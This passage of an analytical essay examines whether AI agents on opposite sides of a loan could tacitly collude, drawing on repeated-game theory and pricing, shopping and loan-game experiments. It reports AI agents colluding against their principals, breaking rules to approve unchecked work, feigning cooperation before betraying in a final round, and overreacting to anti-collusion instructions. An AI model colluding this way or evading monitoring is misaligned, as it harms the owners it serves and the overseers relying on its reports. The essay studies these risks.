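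This comes to about 11 points when 87% of the work is correct, 36 when 95% is, and 196 when 99% is. The more reliable the other side is, the harder it is to keep a monitor from approving its work without checking it. Most compliance certificates are presumably accurate, so a lender's agent would have the same incentive to approve them unchecked.

Luo and colleagues instead trained one model with rewards that depended on whether it had seen the log. Both agents broke the rule in 65% of rounds before this training and in 1% afterwards, and they did about as well on their own tasks as before.

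The game is harsher than loan monitoring, because its rule was impossible to satisfy and accepting was usually the right answer. Lenders can normally ask for bank statements. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a version of the same game to test what happens when the rule can be satisfied. Once agents that had been approving each other's work could send complete logs, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

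Correcting the incentive alone worked much less well. Cahyono tested three models, and pairs that had never received the reward never colluded. But pairs that were already colluding still accepted each other's unverified work after learning that the reward had stopped, in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. When Cahyono replaced one agent while the reward continued, the new pair was colluding within five rounds in 43 of 60 runs. A lender that discovered a badly designed score might therefore have to reset its agent's records as well as fix the score.

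### A platform, its sellers and a biased shopper

In that game both agents had the same job, whereas a monitor and a borrower have different ones. The nearest simulation with different roles is in Affonso (2026), *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, which models online shopping with a platform, six sellers and an AI agent that shops for consumers. The platform decides how much its rankings depend on quality and how much on what sellers pay. It also controls badges and decoy products. Sellers choose how much to bid for prominence and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the AI shopper. The shopper follows a fixed formula and does not learn. The formula favours products that are near the top of the list, carry badges or have manipulative descriptions.

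The platform and each seller learn separately by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns in each situation. They exchange no messages but respond to rough averages of the sellers' recent bids and manipulation. Affonso ran the market 100 times for 20,000 rounds each and measured consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, over the last 40% of rounds.

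| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change from a fair market |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fair market) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Consumers lost 37.1% when both sides learned, compared with the 17.4% they would have lost if the two effects simply added up. The combination therefore accounted for the other 19.7 percentage points. When Affonso replaced the shopper with one that judged only quality and price, this extra loss fell to 0.7 points. This shows that the extra loss depended on a bias that the platform and sellers could exploit, and that they could do so without an agreement.

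Surprisingly, sellers' manipulation helped consumers when the platform ranked products by quality. Affonso argues that better sellers earn more per sale and so can invest more in their descriptions, but the paper's formula for sellers' profits includes no cost for manipulation. A simpler explanation is that manipulation works best near the top of the list, and a quality ranking puts good products there. If the ranking depends on bids, a seller of a poor product can buy a position near the top, where its description will be most persuasive.

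Affonso therefore calls the platform a gatekeeper. When the ranking rule was fixed and only the sellers learned, their learning raised consumer surplus by 7% to 9% as long as bids made up no more than about two-thirds of the ranking. When the ranking depended on bids alone, the sellers' learning cut consumer surplus by 69%. The simulation included no weights in between, so the exact point at which manipulation becomes harmful is unknown.

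Whether this counts as collusion is debatable. In the better-known experiments where rival sellers learn to keep prices high, the sellers profit at buyers' expense. In this simulation, sellers' profits also fell, and only the platform gained, by a modest amount. The simulation is better evidence that two learners can jointly harm a third party than that they learn to cooperate with each other.

### From shoppers to lenders

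In a loan, the lender's owners are in the consumer's position because they rely on a credit committee, or perhaps a second AI system, to decide for them, as the consumer relies on the shopper. The lender's agent resembles the platform because it decides which cases the committee sees and how prominently. The borrower's agent resembles a seller because it writes the description. If the gatekeeper result carried over, a borrower's flattering reports would do little damage as long as the lender's agent ranked cases by risk, but they would become dangerous if it ranked cases by something that helped its own score, such as how smoothly each review had gone. The lender's first concern would then be its own agent's targets rather than the wording of the borrower's reports.

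The analogy fails in one important respect, because a seller wants to be at the top of the list, where its description can win a sale, while a borrower in breach wants to be at the bottom, where nobody reads its file. In Affonso's market, a prominent position makes a seller's persuasion more effective. If a loan monitor hides a case, the borrower has nobody to persuade, so the two agents' efforts might replace each other instead of adding to the harm. Their efforts would reinforce each other more clearly if the monitor had to show the committee every breach but could decide how favourably to present each one.

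The size of the effect also depends on the biases Affonso chose for the shopper. The top position was worth 1.30 in the shopper's formula, while the full range of quality and price was worth only about 0.15. Affonso based these values on tests of real AI shopping agents, which picked from the top half of a list 77% of the time. Nobody has shown that a credit committee or an AI reviewing loans has biases of that size, and a reviewer without them would give the two agents little to exploit.

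Affonso did not simulate loans, but the same four conditions would work in a loan simulation. An experimenter could measure the owners' losses when neither agent learns, when only the lender's agent learns, when only the borrower's agent learns, and when both learn. If the owners lose much more when both learn than the two separate effects would predict, stopping either agent from learning should remove more of the loss than testing that agent alone would suggest.

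## When mutual forbearance pays in a repeated loan

A side deal that depends on repeated dealing lasts only while the lender's agent and the borrower's agent each expect to lose more than they gain by ending it. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999) models regulatory capture as the result of repeated dealings between a regulator and an interest group, and the outcome depends partly on how patient each party is. A small model can show how patient two AI agents would need to be to sustain a side deal.

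### An exchange of favours

The model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the borrower breaches a covenant every quarter. The lender's agent can waive the breach, which lowers its own score by c and is worth w to the borrower's agent. The borrower's agent can give up f to do a favour worth g to the lender's agent.

The favour could be a fee, a renewal, or clean and timely data. Even mediocre data can be a favour. In *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010), a regulator must spend money to produce its own information about a firm, while the firm offers less accurate information for free.

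Let c = 2, g = 3, f = 1 and w = 4, and suppose both agents choose at the same time. Each cell gives the points for the lender's agent, then those for the borrower's agent.

| | Borrower's agent does the favour | Borrower's agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's agent waives | 1, 3 | −2, 4 |
| Lender's agent enforces | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent scores more this quarter by giving nothing, whatever the other does. If they met only once, both would therefore give nothing and score 0, although they could have scored 1 and 3 by both giving.

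Now suppose they meet every quarter, and if either stops, both stop for good. A lender's agent that keeps waiving earns g − c every quarter. If it enforces instead, it collects g this quarter without paying c, and then earns nothing. With a discount factor of δ, waiving pays at least as well if

(g − c) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ g

which simplifies to δ ≥ c ÷ g. The same reasoning for the borrower's agent gives δ ≥ f ÷ w. The exchange lasts if δ is at least as large as both ratios, which are 2/3 and 1/4 here, so the threshold is 2/3. The lender's agent needs more patience because it gives up 2 points to get 3, while the borrower's agent gives up 1 to get 4.

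The threshold also depends on the order of events. Data usually arrives before the lender decides how to respond to a breach, so the lender's agent could take the favour and then enforce, and the threshold is still 2/3. If the borrower's agent does the favour after receiving the waiver, for example by paying a fee, only the borrower's agent can cheat, and the threshold falls to 1/4.

An AI agent's patience depends on how its designers score and train it. An agent that cares only about the current quarter has a discount factor of 0 and would never start the exchange. A factor of 0.95 per quarter, or about 0.81 per year, is easily high enough for the exchange to pay.

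### Separating the pair

A lender could make future favours less certain by reassigning its agents at random. If the pair has a chance s of separating each quarter, next quarter's favours count for δ × (1 − s) instead of δ. With a discount factor of 0.95, the exchange lasts only if

0.95 × (1 − s) ≥ 2/3

The exchange therefore breaks down if the chance of separation exceeds about 30% per quarter. At 30%, a pair stays together for about ten months on average. If pairs were randomly reassigned every three years on average, roughly the interval at the Argentine bank, the chance would be about 8% per quarter and the exchange would continue.

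The result is the same if each agent starts a new exchange with its next partner, because it can do so whether or not it cheated the last one. But if the new partner can look up the agent's record, the agent loses more by cheating, and separation does less to prevent collusion. Most theory covers partners who either stay together forever or change every round. *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships* (Camera and Gioffré, 2024) extends it to partners who change only occasionally, as they do in lending.

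Separation works better when the lender's agent gains little from the exchange. If the agent lost 2.7 points by waiving, rather than 2, the threshold would be 0.9, and a separation chance of just over 5% would be enough. If it lost more than 3, no amount of patience would sustain the exchange.

### When waiving costs nothing

Many lenders' agents might lose nothing by waiving a breach. In the earlier example of silence without a bribe, the agent saved 6 points by not recording one. If c is zero, enforcing never scores better than waiving. If c is negative, waiving is the best choice in a single round, so the agent would waive even if it would never deal with the borrower again and got no favour in return.

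Separating the pair would not help, because any replacement with the same score would make the same choice. A lender could therefore investigate a suspicious run of waivers by replacing its agent. If the waivers stop, the old pair was probably exchanging favours. If they continue, the score may be the cause, although a new pair can also learn to collude quickly, as most new pairs in Cahyono's experiment did.

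### Why repetition alone does not predict leniency

The exchange of favours is only one way the repeated loan could go. The folk theorem in game theory holds that repetition can sustain a very wide range of behaviour. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version for two players in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If both players are patient enough, they can sustain any achievable pair of average scores that gives each more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other did.

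In the loan model, each agent can guarantee itself a score of at least 0 by doing nothing for the other. If the borrower's agent does a favour every quarter and the lender's agent waives every breach, the lender's agent averages 1 and the borrower's agent 3. If the lender's agent waives only every second breach, the averages are 2 and 1. Both arrangements can last at a discount factor of 0.95. Strict enforcement can last at any discount factor, because the borrower's agent has no reason to do favours if the lender's agent always enforces, and the lender's agent has no reason to waive if it gets no favours.

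Repetition could even support the outcome the owners want, in which the lender's agent grants waivers only to firms worth saving and the borrower's agent reports honestly because a lie would end that treatment. So the theory shows that harmful forbearance is possible, not that it is likely. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that some learning algorithms can settle near almost any of these outcomes if they start close enough to it, but experiments are needed to find out which outcomes real learning agents reach.

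Bird and colleagues found that human lenders were more likely to enforce a covenant if they had recently enforced one against the same borrower, and less likely if they had recently let one of that borrower's breaches pass. This could be because pairs of lenders and borrowers settled into different arrangements, but lasting differences between borrowers could also produce the pattern.

### Noise, deadlines and growing debt

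In the model, each agent knows exactly what the other has done. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) studies cartels whose members lack this knowledge. A member who sees the price fall cannot tell whether demand has weakened or a rival has secretly sold more than its share. The members must sometimes punish each other when the price falls, even without knowing the cause, because otherwise they could cheat without consequence.

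A lender's agent would have the same difficulty if it could not judge the borrower's health. When accounts arrive late and incomplete, the firm may be in trouble, or its agent may have stopped cooperating. If the lender's agent mistakes trouble for a refusal to cooperate and ends the exchange for good, this false alarm has the same effect as separation. A 20% chance of separation each quarter reduces the weight on future favours to 0.76, and a 15% chance of a false alarm reduces it to 0.81, so the exchange can continue under either one alone. Together they reduce the weight to 0.65, just below the threshold.

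More forgiving agents could cope with noise better. In *Trading Favors*, Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008) analysed partners who get chances to help each other at random times and cannot see when the other has one. Each favour earns a claim on later ones. In the best arrangements, the position of a partner who has fallen behind improves during quiet periods, which amounts to forgiveness. In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013) similarly found that partners can do better if the favour owed shrinks over uneventful periods.

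Most borrowers do not breach a covenant every quarter, so a real exchange would probably look more like this, with a waiver one year and an easy renewal the next. An auditor who checked only for favours immediately after each waiver would miss it.

AI also lets lenders check borrowers more often. Without noise, more frequent checks make collusion easier, because a discount factor of 0.95 per quarter is equivalent to more than 0.999 per day. But *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) found that when monitoring is noisy and the partners are already very patient, shortening each round or reporting results sooner makes cooperation harder. One day's data is weak evidence of whether the other side is cheating, so partners who react to it will often punish each other by mistake. Moving from quarterly certificates to daily data might therefore disrupt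 a tacit deal between lender and borrower, but it could also disrupt honest cooperation.

**A known end date.** Suppose both agents know that the loan ends in quarter 20 and that they will not deal with each other again. Neither will do a favour in that quarter, because the other will have no chance to return it. Both can foresee this, so neither expects a favour in quarter 19 to be returned either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter.

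In practice people often cooperate for most of a long game with a fixed end. One explanation, which Fudenberg and Maskin discuss, is that each player thinks the other might not be purely calculating. If the borrower's agent sees even a small chance that the lender's agent always returns favours, it may do better by continuing the exchange until near the end. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this small doubt can make possible the full range of outcomes of an endless game, depending on what kind of odd behaviour the players suspect. A maturity date is therefore a weak safeguard, especially since firms often refinance with the same lender.

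The model assumes that the points an agent gives up stay the same each time, but a failing firm usually owes more over time. How this affects the exchange depends on how the agent is scored. Suppose waiving lowers the score of the lender's agent by 2 points when the firm owes 100 million. If the score reflects what the lender will eventually recover, each extra 10 million of debt might add half a point to that loss. At a debt of about 117 million, the loss would be too large for an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 to keep waiving. The exchange might end even earlier, because both agents could foresee this.

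If the score counts only reported losses, growing debt has the opposite effect. Enforcement could trigger a default, and the larger the debt, the more points the lender's agent would lose in a default. If each extra 10 million of debt reduced enforcement's scoring advantage over waiving by half a point, the advantage would be gone at a debt of 140 million. From then on, the lender's agent would keep waiving even if the borrower's agent did nothing in return.

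### Borrowers who watch each other

A lender usually has many borrowers, who may learn how it treats one another. This can sustain an exchange of favours that would fail with one borrower alone. Suppose each borrower breaches a covenant only once every ten quarters. The next exchange with the same borrower has a weight of 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 0.60, which is below the 2/3 needed. But if ten such borrowers breach in turn, and all stop doing favours when the lender's agent enforces against one of them, the agent has an exchange to protect every quarter and will keep waiving breaches.

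The same attention can also make a lender stricter. Suppose a waiver would save the lender 5 million compared with enforcing, but two of its other borrowers would respond by taking risks that cost it 4 million each. The waiver would lose the lender 3 million overall, but an agent that judged each loan separately would still grant it.

Borrowers respond to how a lender treats other borrowers. *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior* (Mayer, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) studied Countrywide, a US mortgage lender that agreed in a legal settlement to ease the terms of some loans. Immediately after the announcement, Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by more than 0.54 percentage points, a relative increase of 10%. The estimated rise was largest among the borrowers who had been least likely to default, which suggests that many of them could have paid. A private waiver for one company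 would presumably attract less attention than this widely publicised programme for households.

Companies also seem to consider what a lender can still do for them. Schiantarelli, Stacchini and Strahan (2020), in *Bank Quality, Judicial Efficiency, and Loan Repayment Delays in Italy*, compared how the same firm treated its different banks in the same quarter. Firms delayed payments to banks weakened by past loan losses, even when they could have paid all their lenders. They did so more where courts were slow to enforce claims on collateral. In the model, a weak bank has less to offer in future, so its borrowers have less reason to repay on time. If a lender's agent lets losses build up, its healthy borrowers could start paying late too.

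A lender may gain more from a reputation for good judgment than from one for strictness. Chemmanur and Fulghieri (1994), in *Reputation, Renegotiation, and the Choice between Bank Loans and Publicly Traded Debt*, model banks that want to be known for choosing correctly between renegotiating a troubled firm's debt and liquidating it. Because banks deal with many borrowers over time, wanting this reputation gives them a reason to put effort into each decision. An AI agent acting for the lender would have the same reason only if its score reflected the lender's reputation.

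### Private equity firms as repeat customers

The closest human precedent for the exchange of favours involves private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and often return to the same banks for the next purchase. Haque and Kleymenova (2024), in *Private Equity and Debt Contract Enforcement*, used US supervisory data from 2012 to 2021, including 6,967 covenant breaches. After a breach, lenders cut available credit by about 11.6% for ordinary companies but by only about 4.5% for companies owned by private equity firms.

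Past dealings seem to explain part of the difference. When several banks lent to the same company, those that had financed another of its owner's purchases in the previous three years were more lenient after a breach, as were those with more money already lent to that owner's companies. A bank that treats one company harshly could lose the owner's future business, which would correspond to a large g in the model.

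This leniency does not seem to have harmed the banks. After a breach, companies owned by private equity firms were no more likely than others to fall at least 60 days behind on payments, and may have been less likely to. Their owners may simply be good at rescuing troubled companies. An earlier version of the study, Haque and Kleymenova (2023), found more leniency at banks with relatively high capital, so the lenient banks were probably not weak ones hiding losses. *Contracting Costs, Covenant-Lite Lending, and Reputational Capital*, by Badoer, Emin and James, found that lenders recovered similar amounts from loans with and without maintenance covenants, and that an owner's reputation could partly replace covenants.

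But repeated dealing does not always lead to leniency. Bird and colleagues found that lenders were more likely to enforce covenants against borrowers they had dealt with before, but less likely to do so against borrowers who could easily raise money elsewhere. A long-standing borrower who cannot raise money elsewhere has little to offer in return for a waiver. For AI agents too, what the borrower could give or withhold may matter more than the length of the relationship.

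### How owners lose while both agents score well

Neither agent's score includes the owners' money. Suppose a firm is worth 130 million and owes 100 million, so its shareholders' stake is worth 30 million, and the firm loses 5 million of value every quarter. Enforcing the covenant now would force the managers to close the loss-making parts, but the lender's agent waives it in exchange for a favour from the borrower's agent.

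| Quarters of waivers | Points for lender's agent | Points for borrower's agent | Shareholders' loss (millions) | Loss to lender's owners (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The firm's shareholders lose first, even though Jensen expected debt to protect them. Once their stake is gone, the lender's owners lose 5 million every further quarter. Both agents' scores keep rising at the same steady rate, so someone who watched only the scores would see nothing wrong.

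Charging the loss to the lender's agent when the firm finally fails may not stop mutual forbearance. An agent with a quarterly discount factor of 0.95 discounts a penalty ten quarters away to about 60% of its full size. If the agent also has a 20% chance each quarter of moving to another loan and leaving the penalty behind, the figure falls to about 6%. Rotating agents to break up an exchange of favours can therefore also weaken their reason to avoid the loss, unless the penalty follows them to their next loan.

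## What learning agents do in repeated games

Two patient agents can both gain by trading waivers for favours, but first they have to discover this. They may learn it from the rewards of their past actions, or draw on patterns they absorbed in training. Most of the evidence on what such agents discover comes from simulated markets in which they set prices. Two rival sellers are in a similar position to the two agents in a loan. The sellers both earn more if they both keep prices high, but each could earn more in the current round by undercutting the other.

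### How a Q-learning agent learns

Many of the early experiments used Q-learning, the method in Affonso's shopping simulation. The agent's running estimates form a table with one number for every action in every situation. Each number is what the agent expects to earn from then on if it takes that action now and its best actions afterwards. After each round, the agent corrects one entry. In the version that Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the rule is

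Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the situation (both sellers' prices in the last round), p is the price the agent chose, and π is the profit it made. The new situation is s′, and max Q(s′, p′) is the highest number in the table for that situation. The discount factor δ is 0.95, and the learning rate α, which sets how far a single round moves the estimate, is 0.15.

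Suppose a lender's agent estimates the long-run value of waiving a breach at 10. It waives, scores 1 this quarter, and reaches a situation in which its best option is worth 12. Its new estimate is

0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (1 + 0.95 × 12) = 10.36

so waiving now looks slightly better than before. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes picks one at random in order to try alternatives, and does so less often as it gains experience.

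The agent can learn to respond one way to a favour and another way to a refusal, because the situation includes the other side's last move. It can learn this even though the rule contains no instruction to cooperate or to punish.

### High prices without an agreement

The best-known result comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020). Two Q-learning sellers with similar products learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price. The sellers also learned to punish undercutting. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both later returned to the high price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* recently tested the same game and found that a seller answered an undercut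 with a price cut 1.3 times as large, so undercutting lost money.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports that the original sellers needed about 1.5 million rounds to reach this point. At one round per quarter, that would take 375,000 years. Even a lender that pooled what it learned from 200 borrowers would need almost 1,900 years, so it would have to train such an agent in a simulation before using it.

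Luo, Schoepflin and Wang therefore studied agents that are already trained and have limited time to adapt to an unfamiliar partner. They asked whether firms that chose their agents sensibly would choose ones that collude. When the two sellers had equal costs, this choice was one possible stable outcome for all three kinds of agent tested, including language models. Collusion between Q-learning agents weakened when they played fewer rounds together or started with pessimistic estimates, and weakened substantially when the sellers' costs differed.

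Economists still disagree about whether such results reflect strategy or whether agents charge high prices because they never found out that lower ones would earn more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews the dispute. Some researchers have produced high prices by letting the algorithms experiment too little. Others found that the result depends on whether an algorithm also learns from the profits it would have earned at prices it did not choose.

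Both explanations can be right, in different markets. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* also had Q-learning agents trade a financial asset. Heavy trading moves the price against everyone, so the traders earn more together if they all hold back. They held back 86% of the way to the level a cartel would choose. But when the researchers forced one trader to be more aggressive, the other did not react, so neither was punishing deviations. Traders that counted only the current round's profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, held back even more. The agents held back because random noise had made some aggressive trades look bad, and they had abandoned those trades too early.

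A lender's agent could learn leniency by the same mistake, without the borrower's agent doing anything. Suppose enforcing a covenant scores 3.5 points four times out of five but loses 9 points one time in five, because the borrower defaults. Enforcing then scores 1 point on average, compared with 0 for waiving. An agent with a learning rate of 0.15 that looks only at the current quarter might start with an estimate of 0 for both actions. If the borrower defaulted the first time the agent enforced, its estimate for enforcing would fall to −1.35, and it would then waive every breach except when it experimented. One agent in five would start this way, and others would do the same after defaults later on.

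Learning algorithms also do not reliably produce high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard algorithms in a market where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings were at or near the competitive price. Two of the three exceptions involved the same algorithm, which favours options it has tried less often.

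### Language models as sellers

Language models need far fewer rounds, because their training data already includes information about markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent rounds, and its own short notes. Lee reports that the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level within runs of 300 rounds, although nobody had mentioned coordination. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. The agents' notes included concerns about price wars.

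Keppo and colleagues then varied the conditions, running each one ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. Their sellers used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each product cost 1.00 to supply. With two sellers, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which would maximise their joint profit, was about 1.92. "Patient" agents were told to use a discount factor of 0.95, and "impatient" ones to consider only the current round.

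| Sellers | Price | Above 1.47 by |
|---|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one of which sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
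| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

The agents' patience affected the outcome as theory predicts, even though it was specified only by a line in their instructions. A difference in model size hardly changed the final price, because the larger model set a price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

The figures for larger groups make collusion look more fragile than it was. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. Lee used the same demand and costs and calculated a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers. The four patient agents charged about 23% above that price, roughly the same markup as the two patient agents.

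Keppo and colleagues also ran some of the conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 2.31, more than the monopoly price that would have maximized their joint profit. An instruction to avoid collusion lowered the price to 1.04, which is close to the product's cost and well below the competitive price. A lender's agent told only not to collude might overreact in the same way and refuse waivers that would benefit the owners of both the lender and the firm.

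### Different models in one market

A borrower and a lender might buy their agents from different suppliers, which could make it harder for the agents to coordinate. Lee tested the effect of mixing models among sellers, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 rounds without communicating. The markets had one, two or four different models, and Lee ran each combination 20 times. Lee measured collusion by profit, where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a monopoly would earn.

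When all four sellers used the same model, the average was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and −15% for GPT. GPT's score was negative because its prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because its sellers competed.

Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets shared by Gemini and Claude averaged 92%, more than either model achieved alone, while markets with all four models averaged 2%. Mixed markets averaged 31% overall, compared with 40% for unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of models mattered more than whether they were mixed. For example, markets with at least two GPT sellers almost never settled on a stable price.

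Gemini raised the price but gained less from the increase than any other model except GPT. It always opened at 3.00, higher than any other model's average opening price, and its partners then settled a few cents below it and took more of the customers. In a loan, the agent that moves first might likewise benefit less than the other agent.

Punishment does not seem to have kept these prices high. When a rival newly undercut them after round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. In most of their markets, prices had stopped changing. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices froze at the opening level of 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Two agents managing opposite sides of a loan could likewise keep repeating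 waivers that benefit neither of them, because neither tries anything else.

How a firm sets up its model can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups in the market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. In the first, each agent saw the full history, including its rival's prices, and chose a price every round. Two such agents could keep prices well above cost. In the second, each agent saw only a summary of its own profits and, every 25 rounds, chose the probabilities that a program used to draw its prices. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price.

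When the researchers paired agents with different set-ups, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. Prices never settled, so an auditor looking for a stable agreement would have missed this pattern. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine how a firm has deployed an agent, as well as the agent's model and instructions.

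### Whether anyone enforces the high price

A high price can last because the threat of punishment deters each seller from cutting it, or because neither seller reacts to anything. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* distinguishes between these explanations by copying a market mid-run and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round. Everything else, including the random draws, starts out the same, so any later difference comes from the cut. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the original.

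The researchers applied this test to small language models that they had trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. What a model learned depended on its training partner:

- **A copy of itself.** The model learned to add a fixed amount to its cost and ignore its rival. Its prices ended near the competitive level.
- **A rival that copied the model's last price.** The model learned to keep its price high because any cut came back to hurt it. It never learned to punish.
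- **A rival that often undercut.** The model learned to match its rival's cuts.

The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Pairs of the second and third kinds charged about twice their cost and earned roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit, so they could not be told apart by prices and profits alone. They differed in how the rival responded when one model was forced to cut its price by 10%. In the second kind of pair, the rival ignored the cut, so cutting increased profit. In the third kind, the rival matched the cut in full and cutting lost money, though this held in only four of nine training runs.

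The rival that often undercut would have stopped for ten rounds if the model had started a price war. The war would have been profitable despite its initial cost, but the models almost never tried it. In about 40,000 responses to undercutting per training run, they started a war between 5 and 23 times, too rarely to learn from. When the researchers forced a war in one response out of ten, the models learned to start wars themselves, although in three of four runs they did so only in situations like those where wars had been forced. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned to start the war in 49 of 50 runs, but with about 30 times as much experience.

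Enforcing a covenant is like starting a price war, because it hurts the lender now but may improve the borrower's behaviour later. A lender's agent that starts with a strong habit of granting waivers might never enforce often enough to learn whether enforcement works. If it learned that habit from human lenders, who seem to let most breaches pass, it would have seen few examples of enforcement. It would be lenient without any side deal, and a borrower's agent trained alongside it would learn to expect leniency.

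The study also tested models that had received instructions but no training in the market. Of nine that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. A model with no future profits to protect produced the same correlation between one seller's price and its rival's previous price that Fish and colleagues had treated as evidence of punishment. The agents' written responses were also poor evidence of punishment, because models other than GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but did not retaliate.

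These results may understate what a lender's agent could learn. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a large lender's model might have, and the researchers trained them for at most a few hundred steps.

### A loan game with eight rounds

One published test involves a loan. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 24 games in which cooperation and self-interest conflict. In the loan game, a lender offers between 0 and 10 units at an interest rate of 0%, 20% or 40%. The borrower turns each unit into 1.6 units and then either repays with interest or defaults. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses the whole loan and the borrower pays a penalty of 2. The two play eight rounds.

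With a loan of 10 at 40% interest, the borrower produces 16. If it repays the 14 it owes, it keeps 2 and the lender earns 4. If it defaults, the lender loses 10 and the borrower keeps 14, as much as it would keep from seven rounds of repayment.

Now suppose the game never ends and the lender never lends again after a default. Repaying is worth 2 ÷ (1 − δ) to the borrower and defaulting is worth 14, so repayment is sustainable only if the discount factor δ is at least 12 ÷ 14, or about 0.86. Lower interest makes repayment easier to sustain.

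| Interest on a loan of 10 | Lender earns if repaid | Borrower earns by repaying | Borrower earns by defaulting | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 | 14 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 14 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 14 | 0.86 |

As with evergreening, a lender can get a borrower to repay by offering cheaper credit. Here, though, the lender has no old loan to protect and simply earns less.

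The models' instructions included the game's length of eight rounds, so large loans should unravel from the last round backwards, as favours do when a loan has a known end date. A loan of 1 unit survives because the penalty of 2 is larger than the 1.4 the borrower owes. If both sides reasoned this way throughout, the lender would offer 1 unit at 40% in every round, earning 3.2 in total, and the borrower would earn 1.6. With loans of 10 units and full repayment, the lender would earn 32 and the borrower 16.

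The models did better than this reasoning predicts. Their behaviour scores ranged from 74 to 93 out of 100, compared with 81 for human players and 42 for a program that always acted selfishly. The score gives equal weight to a low default rate, loan size, total gain from lending and consistent repayment. It does not show the default rate directly, but it puts rough limits on it. The top score of 93, by a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, is possible only if the average loan was at least 7.2 units and at most 28% of loans ended in default.

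Some agents may have cooperated only until the end of the game was near. In a separate ten-round game that Xie and colleagues describe in detail, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and betrayed its partner in the tenth. Its stated reasons became more self-interested as the game went on, while its messages stayed friendly. This was one episode chosen as an illustration, but it fits the incentives in a final round. A lender could learn little from the good earlier record of a borrower's agent about how the agent will treat the final repayment.

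The loan game has no covenants, monitoring or waivers, so it doesn't test the kind of cooperation that threatens a lender's owners. Cooperation in the game means that the borrower keeps repaying, which benefits both the borrower and the lender and harms nobody else, so a high cooperation score would be good news. If a lender's agent kept waiving a failing firm's breaches, both agents might gain at the owners' expense, and a high score would be bad news.

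### From rival sellers to a lender and a borrower

The pricing experiments are closer to harmful forbearance in one respect, because the agents' cooperation hurts someone outside the game. But in those experiments customers lose and the sellers' owners profit, so sellers can collude while doing exactly what their owners asked. Harmful forbearance on a loan hurts the owners whom the agents are supposed to serve, so it could raise the agents' scores only if those scores differed from the owners' interests. Good scores therefore make harmful forbearance less likely than price collusion, and owners have a reason to correct bad ones.

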